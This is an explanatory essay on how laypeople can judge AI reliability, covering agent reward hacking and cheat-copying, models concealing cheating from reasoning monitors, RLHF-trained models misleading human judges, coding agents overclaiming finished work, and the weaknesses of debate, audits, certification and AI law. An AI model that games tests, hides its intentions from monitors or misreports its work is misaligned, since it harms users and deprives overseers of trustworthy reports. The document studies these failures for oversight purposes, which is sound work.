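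A more dependable way to find out why a model did something is to change one possible cause and see whether its behaviour changes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with AI agents that had seen another agent cheat on a programming task. Many wrote that they had copied the cheat because the team's records showed it had been accepted. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the reason they gave was at least partly true.

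A model's reasoning can reveal an intention to cheat, and developers use this evidence to catch misbehaviour. They can lose it if they also train the model against such reasoning. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for such reasoning in 2025, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Users have less access to this evidence than developers because, according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show them a summary of the reasoning.

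### Training on human approval

Chatbots are persuasive partly because developers train them to give answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind people prefer. If those people can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, training rewards both.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models in this way to answer questions about a long text and to write programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training didn't make the models more accurate, but people approved incorrect answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

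Nobody had told the models to mislead. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the human judges had designed. Their code also became harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

The same pressure may also lead agents to make false reports. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still often misreported their work.

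### Reports of finished work

Someone who can't read the code an agent writes depends heavily on the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program kept failing because some database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent had added a routine to create the tables, but the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out.

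Yang and colleagues then checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. Some of these claims were minor, such as a wrong count of items on a to-do list. Among the false claims that users caught and agents admitted, the most common kind overstated what the work had achieved. Users sent about four more messages, on average, to sort out each problem.

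These reports are hard to doubt because much of what they contain is true. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy". The site was healthy but still running the old version.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on long reviews, such as checking all the files of a payment program for faults. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The table shows what the agents in those runs reported about the unread files.

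| Model | Runs with a file left unread | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Four out of five of these incomplete reviews were therefore misleading, and the share was 94% for the three GPT-5.6 models together. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that looked at every file.

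The rates don't apply to everyday jobs, because the researchers made the tasks large after finding that smaller ones did not reliably produce the problem. But the companies know about the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's faults in its published report on the model, and that Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

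An agent's admission of failure is more believable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Asking agents to be candid may not be enough, since Smyth and colleagues had asked every agent to explain how it decided what to review.

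#### What someone who can't read code can check

Suppose a shop owner has an agent write a program that calculates her invoices. She can't judge the code, but she has last year's invoices and knows what the totals should be. She can run the program on those invoices, including awkward cases such as refunds and discounts, and compare the totals. If 300 typical invoices all come out right, then by the rule of three she can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below 1%.

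She should not show the agent these examples until the program is finished. An agent that can see the expected answers may write code that just outputs them. Some entries in the GPU contests similarly treated the contest's own test cases differently from other inputs. If she shows the agent an invoice that came out wrong, she needs other invoices to test the repair.

She should also test the program where she will use it. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection tested an add-on with a stand-in for the real software. In that test the add-on started in 19 thousandths of a second, and the agent assured the user that it would no longer hang, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Restarting a program, opening a web page on another device or sending a test order takes no programming knowledge, and users exposed several of the false reports by doing something equally simple.

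Some mistakes will get through, so the shop owner needs to be able to undo what the agent does. The simplest precaution is to keep a copy of her records where the agent can't reach it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the data and the means of recovering it, and notes that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't limit its access. She could also run the new program alongside her old method for a month before relying on it.

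These checks would reveal little about faults that don't affect the results she sees, such as a security hole that exposes her customers' addresses. To find those, she needs someone or something that can examine the code.

### A second AI as the checker

The cheapest option for checking an agent's report is another AI model, which can be useful if it has the records of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra agents' reports and the records behind them, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they also told it what kinds of discrepancy to look for, it flagged 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. A user could copy these instructions by asking the model to compare each claim with the record and to check that each test covered what it was reported to cover.

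#### Debate

When there is no record to compare with, two models can argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a long story and debated the answer to a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story, but they could see which of the models' quotations came from it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

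Some of that gain came from learning what was in the story. To separate this from the benefit of having an opponent, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) compared human debates with advice from a single person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after advice from a single person.

Other experiments found no benefit or mixed results. In two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people who were given written arguments for competing answers to hard reading questions did no better than people without the arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

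Debate therefore looks most promising when the judge does not have a document but can verify the debaters' quotes from it. There is much weaker evidence that debate helps people who lack the training to follow the argument. If two models disagree about a patient's X-ray, she learns that at least one is wrong, but she may have no good way to tell which.

#### Shared mistakes

Two models that agree may both be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

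Sánchez found a similar tendency among models from six companies. Of the financial questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more. That figure fell to 14% after a provisional regrading that accepted more forms of a correct answer, so the size of the overlap is uncertain, but the models' failures were correlated under both gradings. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, agreement among the models is some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than if they failed independently.

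#### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Models that work together can also lead each other to misbehave. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty. A correct program would fail that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test.

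7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether it had been accepted. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents based on other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, though less often in some cases. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

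Adding an AI reviewer solved only part of the problem. The reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the team's records, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. When agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two.

Every problem in these experiments had a test that honest work could not pass, which gave agents a much stronger incentive to cheat than most jobs would. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The results still suggest asking for an AI's second opinion in a new conversation, without the first agent's work history or any sign that its work has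 been approved.

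## Relying on experts, auditors and certificates

A second AI can check the first one's work, but then somebody has to vouch for the second one. Most people eventually rely on other people, such as a radiologist who has used the program, a laboratory that tested it, or an organisation that certified it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be justified in believing the output of a system that nobody fully understands. Economists have measured what inspectors report when the companies they inspect also pay them.

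### Believing a result without understanding it

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to anyone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. Large simulations and neural networks are opaque to everybody in this sense, including the people who build them. If people were justified in believing a result only after checking every step behind it, nobody would be justified in believing the results of these systems.

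Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, avoid this conclusion with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their version:

if S believes p because of a result from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S is justified in believing p

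Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine may have made a good cup by luck. In Goldman's theory, the drinker doesn't need to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement in a second step, where anyone who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons.

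They name four sources of such reasons. Verification and validation are among the strongest, because they rest on mathematics and measurement. A history of successes and failures also counts. Expert knowledge is rather weak on its own, because one expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic. The fourth source is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models of the same thing and check whether the results agree. For example, one team compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with one that represented whole populations. Agreement suggests that a result doesn't come from one model's simplifications. But separately built models can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so they need to differ in ways that matter.

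High accuracy alone is not enough reason to rely on a system. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán extends computational reliabilism to learned models and discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to pick out criminals from about 1,850 ID photos. The network reached an area under the curve of 0.95. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, as it should if the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

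Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing the network's verdicts, because it did not draw on what researchers know about the causes of crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West offered a simpler explanation, that the people without convictions were smiling slightly in their photos and the network had learned to detect smiles. If so, the validation failed in an ordinary way, because the test photos contained the same accidental difference as the training photos.

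### Whether the inner workings matter

All four sources lie largely outside the system. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) objects that a machine's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Opacity also hides errors, he argues, because someone who knows nothing about how a system works has little idea where its mistakes might come from or what they might look like.

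A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia illustrates the objection. It learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, uses the case to show that technical performance and built-in expert knowledge aren't enough without wider scrutiny by doctors. However, the doctors could object only because somebody had looked inside a model. According to Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), the researchers noticed the problem by reading a simple model made of rules. They then decided against using a more accurate neural network trained on the same data, for fear that it had learned the same pattern and similar ones.

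A demand for complete transparency would go too far. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that scientists' minds are opaque too. A scientist can publish data and arguments but can't accurately describe every mental process that led to a conclusion, and other scientists rely on the conclusion anyway. This argument doesn't answer Alvarado, who can accept that people need only some knowledge of a system's inner workings.

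Other critics doubt that a good record is enough. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability can't by itself justify relying on deep learning. Humphreys was concerned with errors that are too rare to change a system's success rate much but too serious to ignore. For example, a face-recognition program that has always named the right suspect might name an innocent person. Humphreys thought that one such error could be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

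Durán (2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*) replies to Humphreys that the right response depends on the cause of the error. If the error doesn't recur when someone reruns the program under similar conditions, a random fault probably caused it and users can keep their trust. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in the pandemic, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program. If they had been relying on the wrong kind of evidence, they should replace it with better evidence. If nobody had thought of the problem, other experts have to step in. This last case happened with NarxCare, a program that warns American doctors about possible drug misuse, when it flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

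Running a program again can identify a one-off computer glitch, but it is a poor test for many AI systems. An image classifier would normally repeat its mistake, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic. A language model may make a serious mistake in only one run out of ten and still have a lasting tendency to make it. In both cases, a user needs to know how many other inputs would lead to the same kind of mistake, which requires further tests or an examination of the system's internal workings.

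In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software put a number into a memory space too small to hold it. The software had worked well on the slower Ariane 4. Durán treats this as a case of relying on the wrong evidence, because the software's good record came from a different rocket.

### A robot in a bomb laboratory

Schmidt and Blatt accept most of this theory but think it gives too little weight to the people who use the results. They worked with KIARA, a German project that develops robots for emergencies such as dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material. A police officer steers the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory, and it maps the radiation inside.

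The robot's map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may be misleading in a room contaminated by something else. It also doesn't show alpha and beta rays when gamma rays mask them. An officer who knows this will be careful about an area that looks clear, while an untrained officer may walk into it. Both see the same map, but only the trained officer forms beliefs reliably, so Schmidt and Blatt assess the reliability of the person and the machine together.

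They also argue that the required success rate rises with the harm an error could do. They don't give a formula, but a simple one shows why. Suppose the map is right with probability p when it marks an area as safe. Checking the area by hand costs c, and relying on a wrong map costs L. Relying on the map is worthwhile only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking:

(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

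If an error costs ten times as much as a check, the map has to be right 90% of the time, and if it costs 10,000 times as much, 99.99% of the time. By the rule of three, showing 99.99% accuracy would take 30,000 tests without an error. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that higher stakes call for more knowledge of how a model reaches its conclusions, as well as more testing from outside.

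The officer can't gather this evidence herself. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and she can't judge their work. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that she, her commander and the public need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves overseen by other experts. Certifiers would examine how officers are trained as well as how the robot performs. Developers would have to give them a "construction model", which lists the main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. In requiring this, Schmidt and Blatt concede part of Alvarado's objection, since someone, though not necessarily the officer, needs to know about the robot's internal workings.

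Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting certifiers, because critics there are free to expose misconduct. But critics can't expose misconduct until somebody finds it, and a layperson may still have to decide whether to believe a certifier or its critics.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) discusses how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Suppose the company selling an X-ray program sends a scientist who tells a clinic's manager that the program is ready for use, and a radiologist at the clinic tells her it isn't. The manager can't judge the science, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she could still use.

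She can listen to their arguments and notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, even if she can't tell whether a premise is true. For example, if the radiologist objects that the trial included only 21 patients with a collapsed lung and the scientist replies by praising the size of the whole trial, she can see that the scientist hasn't answered the objection. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that a person is good at debating. Written replies reduce that advantage and give her something to show a third expert.

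She can ask what other experts think, but their number matters only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the manager knows the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add nothing to it. If A already believes a claim, the weight of B's agreement is

P(B agrees | the claim is true and A believes it) / P(B agrees | the claim is false and A believes it)

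A follower agrees whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and B's agreement should not change the manager's mind. If B would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, the ratio is 3, and B's agreement triples the odds that the claim is true. Ten hospitals that recommend a program because they all read the same company trial are close to being followers, unlike ten that each tested it on their own patients.

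She can also check an expert's credentials, which are other experts' judgments of that expert. A radiologist has a medical licence and years of training tested by exams. AI auditors have nothing as well established. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes standard ways of training and accrediting them as still at an early stage.

Experts' interests are easier for a layperson to judge. The scientist's employer makes money if the clinic buys the program, and the radiologist may fear being replaced by it. Each interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't share it, though it doesn't make the expert wrong. Testimony against a person's own side deserves more weight, as when the defence's expert in the Caneiro murder case praised the code of the prosecution's DNA software.

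Goldman thought the best evidence might be an expert's track record. The manager can check some of an expert's claims without sharing the expert's knowledge, because their outcomes become clear with time. For example, people who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. The manager can ask both experts to write down how many of the next 500 patients the program will get wrong, then have the clinic compare the program's readings with later scans and diagnoses. If the scientist predicts 15 errors, the radiologist predicts 60 and the clinic finds 55, she can see that the radiologist did better without understanding neural networks. However, this doesn't work for very rare errors, because both experts would probably predict none.

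### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

Certifiers usually have an interest too, because somebody pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year experiment on this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

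The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited some plants without warning soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so the difference was due to their incentives rather than their skill.

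The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The industry they studied also makes audits easy to recheck, because a second engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney, while people rechecking an AI audit may first have to argue about what to measure.

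### Who pays AI auditors

AI audits today resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the new one.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Most AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Chance | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company, or the auditor's own funders |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Rarely | Yes, at some plants without warning | Rarely |

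New York City's law on hiring software comes close to repeating the old arrangement, because employers choose and pay the auditor. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 summaries. That doesn't prove that the others broke the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The audit also only compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool that chose people at random could pass.

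An auditor who takes no money from a developer may still depend on the developer for access. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations. When it published its assessment of GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. This disclosure helps readers, but they can't know whether an evaluator under such an agreement could have published a damning report. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute don't need the companies' money, but they too have mostly relied on companies to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models.

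### What auditors receive and what they do with it

Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which mostly examines a finished system's results, from assurance, which also examines how people built and run the system and can begin before release. In their version of assurance, an outsider establishes who was responsible for what, interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and inspects the data, the models and the test results. The outsider then rates each stage against a table of good practices and recommends improvements. They tried this on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their views. The early results were encouraging, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

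ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Several companies, including Anthropic, advertise that they are certified to it. The certificate means that an outside body has examined the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures. It does not mean that any particular answer from the company's chatbot is likely to be right.

#### Safety cases

In riskier industries, the developer often gives the assessor a safety case, the kind of written argument that Waymo uses for new releases. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe". Smaller claims that together would establish the main claim come next, followed by the evidence for them, such as tests, measurements and proofs. A reader can ask at each step whether the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one.

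A good safety case can also justify expecting more failure-free hours from the same test record. Testing alone usually gives a system an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that someone with good grounds for being 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as it has already completed. After 10,000 hours of testing, the operator could run a few copies for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, then use that record to justify running more copies the next year. But the 95% confidence has to come from a nearly complete understanding of the system, which nobody has of a learned model, so a safety case for such a model may look the same on paper without justifying the tenfold expectation.

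The best-known weakness of a safety case is that the person writing it usually knows what it has to conclude. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. It left about 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved. Most of the people involved treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

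Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to attack a safety case before anyone relies on it. A layperson who can't follow the safety case can ask who was paid to find fault with it and what the developer changed as a result.

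#### Access and levels of assurance

What an auditor can find depends on what the developer lets her see. In the tests with planted flaws, auditors did much better with tools that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. A construction model or a list of known failures would help them decide where to look. Insiders have this information but also a reason to want a good result. Kim and colleagues describe the choice between inside and outside auditors as a trade-off between access and independence.

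*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, meant to make clear how audits of the companies that build the most advanced models differ. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Auditors would need access to non-public information at every level.

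A published level of audit thoroughness would help laypeople, because "independently audited" can currently mean either a week testing a chatbot or a year inside a company. They would also need to know the findings, because a thorough audit can have a bad result.

### What the law requires now

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria set in advance, according to the definition quoted in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. The agency thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers, but considered it impractical to require certification for every AI system. Some commenters, including OpenAI, supported government licences for the most powerful models. Others warned that licences would protect large companies from smaller competitors.

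No general American law requires AI systems to be certified. Medical software is an exception, since a program that analyzes X-rays normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

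The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan, will have stricter duties. They will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

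Even then, an outside body won't examine most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The supplier of a hiring tool will usually do its own assessment, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which Europeans know from toys and kettles. An applicant who sees the mark may well assume that an independent laboratory has tested the tool. Separate European rules are again stricter for medical software, and already require an outside assessment of most programs that help with diagnosis.

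International promises are even looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could release a model without outside testing, say that testing wasn't appropriate, and still claim to have kept its promise.

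### Whether labels make people trust the right systems

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a real Swiss label for digital services. People were more willing to trust and use an AI system with the label, both for minor matters and for important ones such as medical diagnosis. The label eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system performed. The survey used imagined systems, so it could not test whether the label led people to trust better systems.

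A label's value as evidence depends on how often bad systems get it, which a customer can't see from the label itself. Suppose half of all systems are good, and 80% of the good ones carry a label. If 60% of the bad ones carry it too, a labelled system has a 57% chance of being good, only slightly better than the 50% chance for one picked at random. If only 5% of the bad ones carry it, the chance is 94%.

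Products with a label can even be less trustworthy than those without one. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe with a separate database of sites that sent spam or harmful software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe checked little before awarding the seal, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised.

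A layperson who sees a certificate can look up what the certifier tested, which version it tested, who paid, and whether the certifier has ever refused or withdrawn a certificate. If it has never refused one, a low standard is a more likely explanation than uniformly excellent applicants.

### When procedures take the place of evidence

An organisation that has no evidence about a system's reliability can still write a policy about using it. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that this has happened in the law. One public database lists 2,293 incidents of lawyers filing documents with court cases invented by AI. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, examined the rules, guidelines and training materials on AI for that state's courts. They tell lawyers to understand what each tool can and can't do, check its work as thoroughly as the task requires, and review a document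 carefully before signing it.

To follow this advice, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely she is to notice them. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available. Published studies give error rates for particular tools at one moment, but they don't grade the errors by seriousness or measure how often lawyers catch them. Williams finds policies, checklists, compulsory training and human review in place of this evidence. In a 2026 survey of heads of corporate legal departments, 83% couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working.

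In Williams's example, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material despite the firm's written policy that lawyers must independently verify AI output. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much checking the tool and the task required. But a lawyer can look up a citation without knowing the tool's error rate. Williams agrees that tools for this already exist, so this lawyer seems to have ignored a procedure that would have worked.

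Omissions are better evidence for Williams's argument. If an AI tool leaves out an earlier decision that the court must follow, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. The lawyer can find it only by repeating the research she wanted the tool to do. She can review the draft as carefully as the rules demand, sign it honestly, and still not know how likely such a gap is. Her signature makes her responsible for the mistake, which helps her client afterwards, but it makes the mistake less likely only if she can do something to prevent it.

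Official approval can also mislead. The New York courts' technology division decides which AI tools judges and staff may use, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. Under the courts' policy, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. A clerk who knows only that a tool is approved could easily assume it is suitable for that work.

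Procedures are still useful. Requiring someone to look up every citation catches invented cases, and records of who checked what help investigators after a failure. But a procedure is evidence of reliability only if somebody has measured how many errors it catches. Back-checks were used to do this in Gujarat, and a law firm could do it by planting mistakes in some drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

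The New York guidance mostly leaves such measurement to users. It advises legal aid organisations, which help people who can't afford a lawyer, to establish their own error rates. If an organisation checks 50 documents and finds no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. It would have to repeat the check when the model changed, and other organisations would be duplicating the work with different methods. Williams would prefer shared tests maintained for the whole profession, along with software that lets each organisation run them on its own confidential documents. For now, people with cases to decide are testing the tools themselves, and at least one judge has run improvised reliability experiments on an AI tool during a dispute.

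## Who must prove that the machine worked: courts and elections

Courts can't postpone a verdict until somebody has measured how reliable a piece of software is. If neither side can show whether a machine worked, the side with the burden of proof loses on that point. In a criminal trial, that side is normally the prosecution. But the law can make the prosecution's job easier with a presumption, which is something a court accepts as true until a party gives it reason for doubt.

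A British scandal over ordinary accounting software showed the harm that presuming a computer worked correctly can do. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them pay for any shortfall between the cash they held and the total in Horizon. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Some went to prison, although faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't.

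### The rule before and after 2000

Until 2000, courts in England and Wales did not assume that a computer had worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless two conditions were met. First, there had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. Second, the computer had to have been operating properly at the time, or any fault must not have affected the document's accuracy.

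This became a burden as computers spread. In *DPP v McKeown*, a drink-driving case, the clock in a breath-testing machine was wrong. Nobody had shown that the clock affected the alcohol reading, but the dispute went to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, where the prosecution won in 1997.

In the same year the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors therefore don't have to call an engineer to vouch for a phone bill that nobody disputes.

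In principle, a defendant can overcome the presumption quite easily. If she shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked, to the standard required in a criminal trial. The Law Commission realised that defendants might know nothing about the machine. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, the Commission expected courts to ask for very little evidence in such cases. It trusted them not to convict people merely for failing to produce evidence they could not get.

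### What a postmaster would have needed

A postmaster who suspected Horizon had to show that it could create a false shortfall, and preferably that it had done so in her branch. She needed the full record of her branch's transactions, Fujitsu's records of faults, and an expert to interpret them. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, where support staff described faults and how to deal with them, and a separate system for tracking individual problems. Together they held many thousands of entries. Postmasters could not look at either, and many did not know they existed.

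The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that judges often refuse to order disclosure of such records when computer evidence is in dispute. Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about faults in Horizon, without success. That year Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a fault that affected about 60 branches, and a note of their meeting warned that it could affect court cases over Horizon's figures, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

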